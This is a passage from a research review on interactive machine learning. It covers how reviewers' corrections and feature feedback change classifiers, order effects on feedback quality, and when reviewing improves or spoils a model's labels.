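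For example, suppose a linear sorter gives "personal" a probability of 90 percent, and a double exclamation mark adds 0.5 to the log-odds. The derivative is 0.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.9) = −0.4, so marking the double exclamation mark adds a penalty of 0.16$\lambda_1$ to the loss. If training halves its weight and the sorter stays equally confident, the penalty falls to a quarter. Training keeps reducing the weight as long as this lowers the penalty by more than it raises the loss from wrong answers.

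Ross and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 1,000 in most of their experiments, so that the first two terms were of similar size. They decided against rewarding the model for using relevant features, because even a relevant feature should have a small derivative when the model's prediction is already confident, and nobody knows in advance how large that derivative should be. They also chose to penalize the use of marked features rather than delete them, because people's marks may be imprecise.

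On toy images where two rules worked equally well, the network always learned the rule about the corner pixels. Making it use the other rule took marks on about 1,000 images, 5 percent of the dataset, but 50 marked images were enough when the program included some in every small training batch. At intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of both rules.

### Fixes that don't add up

An update can do exactly what the user asked without improving the classifier. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) examined this in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*. They recruited 25 researchers and students with some machine learning experience and gave each a classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and it was trained on 400 reviews with about 6,460 words and phrases as features.

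Each participant went through the 56 words that best separated the two classes and chose whether to keep or remove each one. The screen showed the word, ten text snippets that contained it, and the model's F1 scores with and without the word, measured on a development set of 100 reviews. The program retrained the model after every removal. The final test used a separate set of 2,500 reviews, which had no influence on what participants saw.

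Participants removed 28 words on average. F1 rose from 0.767 to 0.807 on the development set but fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on the test set. Wu and colleagues interpret this as overfitting, where a model picks up peculiarities of particular items that don't hold for others. The fall wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.230), so it doesn't show that participants made their models worse. But about 17 minutes of work produced no clear improvement on the test set, even though the scores on the screen went up.

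The scores were a poor guide. On average, the better option for a word was ahead by 4 to 5 points. Removing one feature out of 6,460 seems unlikely to make that much difference, so most of the gap was probably noise from retraining the forest and testing it on only 100 reviews. Participants were suspicious of the scores and rated their importance at 1.96 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.24 for the word's positive or negative meaning. But relying on the meaning of words didn't improve the classifier either.

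Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations with different datasets, classifiers and amounts of data. The simulated users accepted edits based on their effect on the development score, how emotionally charged the word was, or a mixture of the two. None of these strategies had a reliable net effect. Edits helped slightly with 500 labelled items and hurt slightly with 5,000. They also helped slightly with film reviews and hurt slightly with tweets and spam. Very strong regularisation made the edits look more useful, but only because it produced models so poor that almost any edit improved them.

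Wu and colleagues propose showing people how the whole model behaves before inviting edits, treating each edit as uncertain evidence, and directing reviewers to check the training data and look for patterns in the errors, but they tested none of these remedies. In the 2009 experiments, co-training did better than constraints, which gives some support to treating edits as uncertain. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that EluciDebug's users generally saw F1 improve as they gave more feedback, perhaps because its explanations gave them more information than a score does.

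### The unstable early period

The "playoff" example suggests that corrections will have erratic effects when training data is scarce. Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues (2008) encountered this problem in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*. Their email program started with 50 labelled messages, ten for each of five folders. Forty-three students had 40 minutes to work through up to 50 more, correcting folders and adding, removing or strengthening keywords. The program applied the keywords through user co-training. Data corruption destroyed 13 of the logs, leaving 30 to analyse.

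For each participant, the researchers compared this classifier with a baseline that was given the correct folders of the messages the participant had handled but no keywords. On 1,051 test messages, the classifier with keywords was better for 17 participants, worse for 12 and equal for one. The largest gain was 54 percentage points and the largest loss was 46. Averaging the published figures over all 30 participants gives 29 percent accuracy for the baseline and 30 percent with keywords.

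Filing messages correctly did not prevent a classifier from getting worse. The participant with the 46-point loss put 92 percent of messages in the right folder, the highest share in the study, while the participant with the 54-point gain filed only 56 percent correctly. Participants who took longer between messages tended to end up with better classifiers, but the statistical evidence for this is weak.

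Keywords can't have been the only cause of these swings. The baseline used none and had correct labels, yet its accuracy ranged from 10 to 56 percent depending on which messages a participant had handled. Stumpf and colleagues took one participant's baseline and added correctly labelled messages one at a time. Accuracy fluctuated wildly until the classifier had about 70 examples. With 50 examples, it correctly classified many of the messages in the Systems folder, but after the 51st it correctly classified almost none. They saw similar instability in every participant's classifier.

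The program marked changed predictions in red, and 12 of the 43 participants complained that a small edit could change the predictions for most or all of the inbox. An undo button let people restore the previous classifier. They used it for only 1.3 percent of their keyword changes, but were more likely to use it when a change had produced many wrong predictions. So people can apparently recognise a bad update by its effects. The study had no group without the button, so it is unclear whether the button improved anyone's final classifier.

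Another precaution, which Teso and Kersting suggest but do not test, is to hide explanations for the first few rounds, when the model is so poor that its explanations could mislead the reviewer. Waiting also has a drawback, since keyword advice should be most useful when there are few labels. A program could perhaps collect the advice from the beginning and apply it only after the classifier's predictions have stabilized.

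### Counting the same evidence twice

Feedback can also cause overfitting when the reviewer bases it on the same messages the model has learned from. The word "playoff" occurred 8 times in the hockey mail and 4 times in the baseball mail. If it were equally common in both, 12 occurrences would still split at least this heavily towards hockey about one time in five. The classifier has already learned a ratio of 2 from this split, which may be due to chance. If a reviewer notices the same pattern in the same messages and raises the ratio to 3, she counts the same evidence twice. The same edit does add information if she follows both sports and knows how people write about them.

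An explanation makes this mistake easier, because it highlights words the model already weights heavily. Participants in the 2009 experiments often gave redundant advice of this kind. Wu and colleagues took their snippets from the training reviews, and the scores for all 56 decisions came from the same 100 development reviews. The development score rose, as expected with such reuse, but the experiment can't separate the effect of reuse from that of poor advice in general, so the evidence is indirect.

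The obvious remedy is to check updates against labelled items that neither the model nor the reviewer has seen. Wu and colleagues note that some tools, including EluciDebug, lack even a development set. But a set used to check every edit gradually stops being independent, because people keep the edits that happen to score well on it. Wu and colleagues therefore mention the reusable holdout, a technique that limits how much each test reveals about individual items in the set, but they haven't tried it with reviewers.

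Co-training is a partial remedy because it also uses unsorted messages. It helped most participants in the 2009 study, which had two folders, but added only about one point on average in the 2008 study, which had five.

### What each method asks of the reviewer

| Method | What the reviewer supplies | What a wrong answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A label | Adds one bad example, which later data can outweigh |
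| Changing weights | A word, a direction and an amount | Shifts every message that contains the word |
| Counterexamples | Marks on the irrelevant parts of an item whose label is right | Adds several bad examples with the same fault |
| Penalty | The same marks | Weakens a useful feature, by an amount that depends on $\lambda_1$ |

Counterexamples can multiply a labeling error. If the reviewer overlooks a wrong label and marks three words in the message, a program that makes five copies per word adds 15 examples with that wrong label. The penalty creates no new labels, but it only works for models whose derivatives a program can compute, which include neural networks but not random forests. Counterexamples work with any classifier, provided there's a sensible way to alter the marked part.

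With accurate marks, the penalty of Ross and colleagues and counterexamples repair artificial faults about equally well. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six methods in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. On clothing images with a misleading patch, test accuracy was 58 percent without feedback, 89 percent with the penalty and 88 percent with counterexamples. A method that rewarded the network for using the right region left accuracy at 58 percent. A model can attend to the shirt and still use the patch, so it makes sense to ask reviewers what is irrelevant, which is probably also easier for them than outlining everything that matters.

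A fault can remain after a correction even when one type of explanation no longer shows it. On images of handwritten digits with a similar patch, Friedrich and colleagues measured the share of the explanation that fell on the patch. The penalty reduced this share from 23 percent to 0 in explanations based on derivatives, which the penalty targets directly. In LIME explanations of the same models, the share fell only from 60 to 32 percent.

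The gains are much smaller when the fault is less artificial. None of the six methods improved accuracy on a set of skin-lesion images, where the network without feedback scored 88 percent. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) compares CAIPI, the penalty and a combination of both in 22 settings. The goal was to stop a network from relying on the background in 1,830 photographs of single people, half labelled male and half female.

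Only two settings beat the original accuracy of 74.6 percent. The better one reached 75.4 percent, or about two more of the 257 test images classified correctly. The penalty alone gave accuracies between 68 and 72 percent. CAIPI with five altered copies per image produced the largest increase in overlap between the network's explanations and the person's feedback, from 0.32 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy fell to 66 percent. The best compromise was a combined setting with an overlap of 0.46 and an accuracy of 74.9 percent.

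Accuracy may have fallen partly because the correction worked. The test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so any link between background and gender presumably held in both, and a network that stopped using the background would lose a useful clue. In the tests with patches, the clue was useless in the test images, which is why removing it helped so much. A developer who judges a correction only by accuracy on data like the training data could therefore reject a useful one.

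*Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, by Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022), also reports better explanations and slightly lower accuracy. Marking the misleading patches lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and marking the clothing that the network should have used lowered it by 2 to 4. But even without feedback, the network hardly relied on the patches, so there was little to gain.

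Researchers often simulate a reviewer who makes no mistakes, so it is harder to establish how well the methods tolerate them. Satriani and colleagues took the marks from known outlines of the people, clothes and patches, as did Hagos and colleagues, and Teso and Kersting assumed that corrections were correct and complete. They all also assumed that someone would notice the fault. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Das and others in which real users' advice about features helped less than ideal advice. Some of the algorithms in that study did worse with the users' advice than algorithms that didn't use it.

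Retraining on labels therefore seems safest when reviewers are unreliable and there is plenty of data. Marking features is worth the added risk when a reviewer has good reason to think a particular feature is spurious. Teso and Kersting suggest giving counterexamples less weight if the marks may be wrong, and a smaller $\lambda_1$ would have a similar effect in the penalty method. Either change would also weaken the good corrections.

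Another option is to catch mistakes before the update. Dix and colleagues describe "skeptical learning", in which the program compares each new label with the reviewer's earlier ones. If she labeled a very similar item differently, the program shows her that item and prompts her to confirm the new label. She can then change either label, or point out a difference between the items that the program should take into account. This can catch a slip, but not a mistake she makes consistently, because those labels would not conflict.

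## How good is the feedback when the model is right 40, 60 or 80 percent of the time?

A reviewer usually has to judge a model's accuracy from the outputs she sees, and the first few may influence her more than the rest. This would be an order effect, a change in people's judgments caused by the sequence of the items. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when early items weigh too heavily and a recency effect when late ones do. Reviewers who see mostly correct outputs first might become careless, while those who see mostly wrong ones first might reject later outputs that are right. The same model would then get different feedback depending on the order of its outputs.

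### First impressions of a video search tool

*Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021) found signs of both reactions. Students used a tool that searched 30 cooking videos based on a neural network's guesses about what happened in each. They chose an action, an object and a place, such as washing a carrot in the sink, and the tool sorted the videos into matches and non-matches. They had to check whether the kitchen staff followed nine policies, such as using pineapples on no more than three days a week. Four policies concerned things the network recognised reliably, such as carrots, four concerned things it often missed or misidentified, such as pineapples, and one was an attention check.

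Everyone checked the same policies, but 57 students started with the network's strengths and 53 with its weaknesses. (The researchers excluded another six for failing the attention check.) Students who started with the strengths got significantly more policies wrong. The effect was modest, with order accounting for about 6 percent of the variation in errors that the experiment's other factors didn't explain. But students who started with the weaknesses underestimated how well the network recognised the things it was good at, and were less confident in those estimates.

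The order made no significant difference to the students' estimates for things the network was bad at. Nourani and colleagues suspect that students in every group overlooked many of the network's failures, because they had to look through the long list of non-matches to find a video the tool had missed.

The paper's conclusion that early success led to over-reliance is an inference. Among the students who saw explanations of the matches, those who started with the strengths reported using the explanations more, which fits that conclusion. But they didn't run fewer searches or finish sooner. They also reached the hard policies at the end of a task that took about 20 minutes, so tiredness could account for some of their errors.

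*On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022) reports the same data again and reviews other experiments with similar results. In a study by Kim and others, early errors reduced people's reliance on an algorithm, while late errors reduced it only temporarily. In a study by Nourani, King and Ragan, a bad start lowered trust among people who knew the subject, whereas novices adjusted their trust to what they saw later. If that holds generally, reviewers who can judge the outputs for themselves, as in most debugging studies, may be especially likely to lose trust in a model that starts badly.

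However, the video task wasn't debugging. The students chose which videos to open and had no way to correct the network.

### When the program picks the items

The reviewer's impression of the model also depends on which items she sees. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020) argue in *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* that active learning can make a model look better than it is, because it selects items the model is uncertain about and misses errors the model makes with high confidence.

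When a model selects which examples a person reviews, the examples and their explanations can together tell a misleading story about the model, which Popordanoska and colleagues call narrative bias. Suppose an email sorter has learned to classify any message containing the word "invoice" as work mail. It classifies the invoice for a child's piano lessons as work mail with high confidence, so it never selects that message for review. The reviewer sees borderline messages with sensible explanations, while the piano teacher's mail keeps going to the wrong folder.

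Subtracting a model's F1 score on test data from its F1 score on the items it queried shows how much the queries overstate its performance. One test used an artificial dataset with 941 blue points and 100 red ones, the red ones in 25 small clusters. A classifier that queried its least certain points kept choosing points around the red clusters it had already found, and it was still missing the others after 140 queries. On average, its F1 score was 0.34 higher on the queried points than on test data (a perfect score is 1).

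On real data, however, the same selection rule made the model look worse than it was on 12 of 15 datasets. A rule that also favoured typical items gave the same count. Overselling appeared on all 15 only after the researchers planted confident mistakes by flipping the labels in 10 of every 100 clusters of items and giving those items 25 times the normal weight. Teso and Kersting's opposing remark, that a reviewer who gets the uncertain cases sees the model at its worst, therefore seems to describe ordinary datasets better. The argument about overselling applies to models with large blind spots, and a developer may not know whether her model has them.

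The proposed remedy is to summarise the whole classifier in a few rules, usually 5 to 30, and let the reviewer look for mistakes herself. On the artificial data this raised the average F1 score from 0.52 to 0.70, and on the unmodified real data it did about as well as active learning. All the reviewers were simulated, though, so the tests measured what the questions would show a person, not what she would conclude from them.

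A reviewer can't assume that the accuracy she sees in a session is the model's overall accuracy. The accuracy she sees may also change during the session, so order effects could matter in practice. Pesenti and colleagues give this as part of their reason for testing order effects.

### A box around a blurred face

The two experiments, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, had 713 participants in total. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. They adapted the face task from the 2020 study by Honeycutt and colleagues. They blurred the photographs heavily because they thought order effects would be harder to detect if every error was obvious.

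Each photograph showed one unobstructed, front-facing face and a box presented as the model's, though there was no classifier. Participants had six seconds to either click a button confirming the box or click where they thought it belonged. The instructions were to move the box if its position could be even slightly better, and to value accuracy over speed. Three people, drawn from those who got five randomly chosen images right, won £10 each.

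The researchers chose half the images to be easy and half to be difficult, based on how close people's boxes came to the true position in two pilot studies, with 19 and 20 participants. A difficult image is therefore one on which people did badly with the model's box in view, not just one where the face was hard to see.

In Experiment 1, 359 participants reviewed the same 40 images in one session. The model was right on 60 percent of them in every group, but its errors came at different times:

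- For the increasing group, it was right 40 percent of the time in the first half and 80 percent in the second.
- For the constant group, it was right 60 percent of the time in both halves.
- For the decreasing group, it was right 80 percent of the time in the first half and 40 percent in the second.

In Experiment 2, another 354 participants reviewed 40 images from a model that was right 40, 60 or 80 percent of the time. After a simulated update, all of them had the same second session, with a model that was right 60 percent of the time. The groups keep the same names because, from the participants' point of view, the model had improved, stayed the same or got worse.

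### How accurate was the feedback?

The table gives average feedback accuracy in Experiment 1 and in the second session of Experiment 2. The columns for confirming everything are derived from the mix of right and wrong boxes and are not in the paper.

| Images | Experiment 1: participants | Experiment 1: confirming everything | Experiment 2: participants | Experiment 2: confirming everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
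| All | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Model's box right | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Model's box wrong | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| Easy | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| Difficult | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

Pesenti and colleagues describe the feedback as high-quality overall, which is fair for the easy images. On those, participants did much better than they would have by confirming every box. On the difficult images, they did slightly worse than if they had confirmed every box, even though they were trying to win a bonus.

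Participants did notice errors on difficult images and corrected much of what was wrong, but they also introduced a similar amount of error into boxes that were already right. The published averages imply that feedback accuracy on difficult images with a wrong box was about 0.55, far above the 0.13 they would have scored by leaving the box alone. When the box was already right, feedback accuracy was only 0.67 on difficult images, compared with 0.92 on easy ones.

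Participants could have produced an average of 0.67 by shifting most of the boxes slightly, or by leaving two thirds of them alone and moving the rest completely off the face. Small shifts would be a natural result of the instructions, because anyone who clicks to improve a perfectly placed box will almost certainly lose some overlap. The difference matters when the feedback is used to update the model, since a slightly displaced box still marks the face, while a box on a blurred lamp would train the model to focus on the lamp.

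Pesenti and colleagues found some sign in their first pilot study that nearly correct errors are harder to fix than absurd ones. On difficult images, people averaged 0.41 when the model's box overlapped the face by a quarter, and 0.63 when it missed the face altogether. But in the second pilot, which used other images, the averages were 0.65 and 0.64. The researchers also used these same scores to select the images, which tends to exaggerate differences, so the first result may be a coincidence.

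These figures all exclude the 6 to 8 percent of responses in which participants did nothing or were still moving the box when time ran out.

### How much did the order matter?

In Experiment 1, feedback accuracy hardly depended on whether the model's accuracy increased, stayed constant or decreased, with group averages of 0.76, 0.75 and 0.76. The only significant difference was that the gap in feedback accuracy between right and wrong boxes was smaller in the decreasing group (0.79 and 0.70) than in the constant group (0.80 and 0.67). Pesenti and colleagues suggest this is because the decreasing group saw most of the errors late, when they had more practice, but add that the difference may be random noise.

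The clearest order effect was in agreement with the model. On difficult images with a wrong box, agreement was 0.19 in the increasing group and 0.24 in the other two. The effect came mainly from boxes that partly overlapped the face, where participants were probably least sure. The researchers interpreted it as a small primacy effect, with early failures making people rely less on the model when an image was ambiguous. The cooking study found an effect in the same direction, but the difference of 0.05 here is very small.

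Fatigue could also explain the difference, since people may accept fewer wrong boxes while they are fresh, whatever they have seen before. The increasing group saw 12 of its 16 wrong boxes in the first half of the session, while the decreasing group saw only 4 in that half. But if fatigue were the cause, the constant group, which saw 8 in each half, should have fallen between the other two. It matched the decreasing group instead, so fatigue doesn't fully fit the results either.

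Experiment 2 avoids this problem because every group saw the same images in the same order in the second session. All three groups averaged 0.78 for feedback accuracy. On wrong boxes, the groups whose model had been right 40, 60 and 80 percent of the time in the first session scored 0.68, 0.69 and 0.70. The gap between right and wrong boxes differed significantly between the 40 percent group and the others, but only by 0.01 to 0.03. If the pattern is real, it goes against the idea that a bad start makes people vigilant. The researchers suggest that people who had seen the model improve may have relied on it a little more. Agreement in the second session was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61, with no significant effect of order.

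Pesenti and colleagues infer that reviewers may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has been updated. If so, developers could use the same reviewers for successive versions. But every group in the second session had been told about an update, so the results don't show whether the announcement mattered. The first session also lasted four minutes at most, and an impression built up over months of work with a model could be much harder to reset.

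Participants' ratings of the model did not depend on order either. On the seven-point index of perceived accuracy and trust, the three groups in Experiment 1 averaged between 3.06 and 3.13, and those in Experiment 2 between 3.34 and 3.43, all below the midpoint of 4. Participants in Experiment 2 filled in the questionnaire after each session, but the paper gives only one average per group, so it doesn't show whether they rated an 80 percent model higher than a 40 percent one.

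With more than 350 participants in each experiment, a large order effect would very probably have shown up. Order mattered more in the cooking study, even though it had only 110 participants, because checking the model's answer there meant watching videos, so relying on the tool saved work. In the face task, participants could judge the photograph themselves, and correcting a box took one click, the same as confirming it.

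Effort does seem to affect what people accept. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. Requiring some of them to correct the errors they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Corrections took very little effort in the face experiments, so those experiments probably show less over-acceptance than there would be if each correction took several minutes. They also cover a single perceptual task in which every photograph contained a face, so participants never had to decide whether the model had found something that wasn't there.

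### Does agreement show trust?

The first session of Experiment 2 is the only one in which different groups worked with models of different accuracy throughout. Average agreement was 0.42 with the model that was right 40 percent of the time, 0.57 at 60 percent and 0.70 at 80 percent. Pesenti and colleagues used these figures to check that their manipulation had worked, and concluded that participants adjusted their agreement appropriately to the model's performance.

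The rise in average agreement doesn't necessarily mean that people trusted the model more as its accuracy increased. If participants' agreement were 0.84 on right boxes and 0.14 on wrong ones at every accuracy level, the average would be 0.4 × 0.84 + 0.6 × 0.14 = 0.42 at 40 percent accuracy, 0.56 at 60 percent and 0.70 at 80 percent. These are almost exactly the published numbers. Other combinations would fit as well, including some in which trust did grow, so we can't tell from the averages whether it did.

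A better comparison is with a reviewer who places every box perfectly. Her boxes would still overlap with some of the model's wrong ones, because three quarters of the wrong boxes in this session covered a quarter of the face region. Her agreement with the model would be 0.51, 0.68 and 0.84 at 40, 60 and 80 percent accuracy. Participants agreed with the model less than she would at every level, and the gap grew from 0.09 to 0.14 as the model improved, so on average they weren't too deferential. The better model placed more boxes correctly, and participants moved many that they should have left alone.

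### When confirming everything scores higher

The paper gives no figures for feedback accuracy in that first session, so the estimates below for 40, 60 and 80 percent were calculated for this report from the averages in Experiment 1. They assume that participants would score 0.80 on right boxes and 0.69 on wrong ones however often the model was right, and that half the wrong boxes would overlap the true one by a quarter.

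| Model right | Participants | Confirming everything | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.73 | 0.475 | +0.26 |
| 60% | 0.76 | 0.65 | +0.11 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 0.825 | −0.05 |

Average feedback accuracy rises slightly as the model improves, but participants' changes help less, and with the 80 percent model they make the boxes worse overall. In 100 boxes from that model, participants raise the average overlap on the 20 wrong ones from 0.125 to 0.69, a total gain equal to about 11 fully correct boxes. They lower the average on the 80 right ones from 1 to 0.80, a loss of 16. With the 40 percent model, 60 boxes are wrong and 40 are right, so the gain is about 34 and the loss is 8.

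The break-even point has a simple formula. If a reviewer gains $g$ on each wrong item and loses $\ell$ on each right one, then she does better than someone who confirms everything as long as the model's accuracy is below

$$p^* = \frac{g}{g + \ell}$$

Here $g$ = 0.69 − 0.125 = 0.565 and $\ell$ = 1 − 0.80 = 0.20, so $p^*$ is about 0.74. The averages from the second session of Experiment 2 give 0.76. $p^*$ depends heavily on how difficult the images are. It is about 0.90 for the easy images in Experiment 1 and 0.56 for the difficult ones, which is why participants fell behind on the difficult images even though the model was wrong on 40 percent of them.

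The same formula applies to labels. In the 2007 email study, participants corrected about half of the classifiers' errors and changed about one in nine correct labels to wrong ones, which gives a break-even accuracy of about 82 percent. This estimate is in the same range, although it comes from only 13 people working with a stranger's filing habits.

The experiments give only indirect support to the assumption that feedback quality stays constant as accuracy changes. They varied the order of the errors more directly than the overall level of accuracy, and in Experiment 2, where the level did vary, the useful figures are missing. Reviewers might look less carefully when errors are rare, as the researchers in the email study suspected, so $g$ would fall as the model improved and the break-even point would be lower. Or they might come to trust a good model enough to leave its right answers alone,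 which would reduce $\ell$ and raise the break-even point. The next section covers a more direct test of the effect of accuracy level, a comparison of text classifiers that were right 76 and 94 percent of the time.

People are reluctant to defer to a model that does better than they do. Nourani and colleagues describe experiments by Sieck and Arkes in which participants predicted jurors' opinions with the help of a statistical model. Participants generally preferred their own gut feeling, even though they were told that the model was right 77 percent of the time.

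### Errors corrected and right answers spoiled

Reviewers are still worth having when the model is right three quarters of the time. Someone who confirms everything gets a high score with a good model but corrects none of its errors. The participants' average score was the same or slightly lower, but they recovered about 65 percent of the overlap missing from the wrong boxes, so their feedback is clearly more useful for finding faults.

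Average feedback accuracy should therefore be read alongside the share of the model's errors that reviewers corrected and the share of its right answers that they made wrong. For labels, both shares are simple counts. For boxes, a researcher would have to set a threshold for a correct box, such as an overlap of at least 0.80, and report how many wrong boxes rose above it and how many right ones fell below it after review. Two groups of reviewers with the same average of 0.78 could differ greatly on these measures.

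The update method determines how to weigh correcting an error against making a right answer worse. Pesenti and colleagues only simulated the update, so it is unclear whether losing a fifth of the overlap on right boxes would do any harm. A network might average out small shifts in random directions over thousands of images. But if people consistently place the box too low, so that it includes the neck, the network would probably learn to do the same.

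A developer could also try to reduce the loss on boxes that were already right by having the program treat very small moves as confirmations. If this halved the loss, the break-even point in Experiment 1 would rise from 74 to about 85 percent. Nobody in these studies tried this, and it would also discard some small but genuine corrections.

Another option is to have the program choose items it is unsure about. A model that is right 90 percent of the time overall might be right on only 60 percent of those, which would put the reviewer back in the range where her feedback is useful. But she would then never see the mistakes the model makes confidently, which Popordanoska and colleagues describe, like the piano teacher's invoice. Adding some randomly chosen items to each session would give her a chance of seeing them. The model would be right about most of the random items, so she would need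 a good reason before changing one of its answers.

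## How does feedback to a weak model differ from feedback to a strong one?

The face experiments never applied the corrections to a model. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) applied the feedback it collected to a weak text classifier and a strong one.

Both models were naive Bayes classifiers that sorted newsgroup emails into hockey and baseball. The weak one was trained on 16 labelled emails and got 76.5 percent of 796 test emails right. The strong one was trained on 200 and got 94.4 percent. Each classifier had its own experiment, for which the researchers recruited 180 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks.

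Participants imagined that they were testing a tool for sorting their boss's emails by sport. Both experiments used the same 20 emails, of which the weak classifier got five wrong and the strong one two. Half the participants saw an explanation that highlighted the three words whose probabilities differed most between the two sports. Within each half, a third gave no feedback, a third confirmed or corrected the label, and a third named the three words they thought most useful and the sport those words indicated.

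Separately from any feedback, all participants also identified the sport each email was about. They were right 91 percent of the time in the first experiment and 92 percent in the second, unsure in most other cases, and wrong only 1 percent of the time. So they could easily have sorted the emails without the classifier, and their judgment was no worse when it made fewer errors. This supports the assumption in the break-even estimates for the face task that reviewers judge about equally well whatever the model's accuracy, at least for an easy task with only 20 items.

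### What the feedback did to the two classifiers

The classifiers did not change during the session. The researchers told people who gave feedback that the update would come after the 20 emails, but applied it after the study ended. For label feedback, they added the participant's 20 labelled emails to the training data. For word feedback, they shifted each word's weights by 20 percent towards the sport the participant had named, as in the "playoff" example.

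| | Weak classifier | Strong classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before feedback | 76.5% | 94.4% |
| Average accuracy after label feedback | 83.6% | 95.1% |
| Average accuracy after word feedback | 86.2% | 95.8% |
| Share of errors removed by label feedback | 30% | 13% |
| Share of errors removed by word feedback | 41% | 25% |

The last two rows are calculated from the published accuracies. The strong classifier could have gained at most 5.6 points, so its improvement had to be smaller than the weak classifier's. But feedback also removed a smaller share of its errors, which the limited room for improvement doesn't explain.

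With label feedback, the likely reason is the amount of training data. Twenty emails more than doubled the weak classifier's training set but enlarged the strong one's by only a tenth. The 20 included emails the classifier had already labelled correctly, so some of the gain may have come from confirmations. Because the classifiers differed in training set size as well as accuracy, the comparison is limited evidence about the effect of accuracy itself. A classifier that is still only 76 percent accurate after thousands of examples, perhaps because its categories overlap, might gain very little from another 20.

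When people gave feedback by suggesting words, they more often suggested words that the classifier already relied on if the classifier was strong. Of the 3,589 words they suggested to the strong classifier, 46 percent were among the three that it weighted most heavily in the email concerned, compared with 23.1 percent of the 3,533 words they suggested to the weak classifier.

Seeing explanations made almost no difference to the updated classifiers, less than 0.2 points in either experiment, but people who saw the highlighted words chose more of them. With the weak classifier, 28 percent of the words they chose were among its top three, compared with 21 percent for people without explanations. With the strong classifier, the figures were 52 and 40 percent.

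Smith-Renner and colleagues tested the weak and strong classifiers in two separate experiments, so they did not randomly assign people to one or the other. This probably matters little for comparing the accuracy gains, because both groups judged the same emails about equally well. It matters more for comparing the participants' opinions.

### The same people with an early and a late model

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020) had each participant teach both a weak model and a strong one, in random order. The models actually retrained after every answer.

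Participants judged from a census profile, which included age, education and occupation, whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year. They first practised on 20 profiles and saw the right answers. They then answered 20 queries from an early model, which was trained on two labelled examples and was right 50 to 55 percent of the time, and 20 from a late model, which was right about 80 percent of the time. The researchers created the late model by simulating 200 earlier queries with correct answers. Both models used active learning to select the profile whose classification was least certain.

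The analysis covers 36 people in three groups of 12. One group labelled profiles without seeing the model's prediction, a second saw the prediction and judged whether it was right, and a third also saw a bar chart of the five features that mattered most to the prediction.

Twenty answers raised the early model's accuracy by 12 to 14 points, depending on the group, even though more than a third of the answers were wrong. Some of this gain may have been easy to get, because most people in the data earn less than $80,000 and a model near 50 percent accuracy can improve a lot just by answering "less" more often. The late model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points in either direction. Ghai and colleagues chose this stage because further correct labels barely helped in simulation, so even a perfect reviewer would have achieved little.

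The participants' own accuracy also fell, from 62–67 percent on the early model's queries to 54–59 percent on the late model's, which is close to guessing. By then the model had learned the easy cases, and the profiles it still classified with low confidence were hard for people too. The email participants were equally accurate in both experiments because both used the same emails. A better model may therefore get worse feedback when the program chooses which items people judge.

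The explanations did not significantly affect how much the models improved, but they did affect how accurately people labelled. Participants who had done well in the practice round labelled more accurately if they saw explanations than if they saw only predictions, but those who had done badly labelled less accurately with explanations and agreed more often with wrong predictions. Ghai and colleagues call this an anchoring effect, meaning that people's judgment shifts towards the model's.

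Anchoring is especially unhelpful with an early model. A model trained on only two people, one of them divorced and well paid, may treat divorce as a sign of a high income. One participant asked, "how is divorce a positive thing?" Someone with less idea of what affects income might accept the prediction, and the model would then be trained on its own mistake. However, the paper doesn't report whether anchoring was stronger with the early model. The effect also needs confirming in a larger study, since each group had only 12 people and the p-values were 0.03 and 0.05.

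The participants who saw explanations could also comment on them. About 45 percent of their 258 comments contained nothing a program could use. Most of the others asked for a feature to count more or less, usually one feature at a time. Some people repeated the same request over several queries to keep adjusting a weight, and one complained that the weights jumped back and forth for the same job. People who saw only the prediction mostly commented on occupation, which wasn't necessarily the feature that had most affected the prediction.

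### Why feedback loses value as accuracy rises

When a model is more accurate, a reviewer has to read more items to find each error, and there are more correct answers she could wrongly change. The table below shows both effects for a hypothetical reviewer who corrects 90 percent of the errors she sees and wrongly changes 5 percent of the correct answers.

| Model accuracy | Errors in 100 items | Items read per error | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled |
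|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60 | 1.7 | 54 | 2 |
| 60% | 40 | 2.5 | 36 | 3 |
| 80% | 20 | 5 | 18 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 95% | 5 | 20 | 4.5 | 4.75 |
| 99% | 1 | 100 | 0.9 | 4.95 |

The reviewer's skill is the same in every row, but reviewing 100 items corrects a net 52 labels when the model is 40 percent accurate and adds slightly more errors than it fixes when the model is 95 percent accurate. *Bias in the Loop* calls changing right answers "overcorrection". It hardly matters at 60 percent accuracy, but for a very accurate model it largely determines whether the review improves the labels.

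The break-even accuracy $p^*$, calculated as for the face task, is about 0.95 for this reviewer. For the email participants it would be about 0.99, with a gain of 0.91 on a wrong label and a loss of 0.01 on a right one. This estimate assumes that they would have given the classifier the same answers they gave the researchers, left its label alone when unsure, and been equally accurate on its right and wrong labels. Reviewers can improve the labels of nearly any model on tasks this easy.

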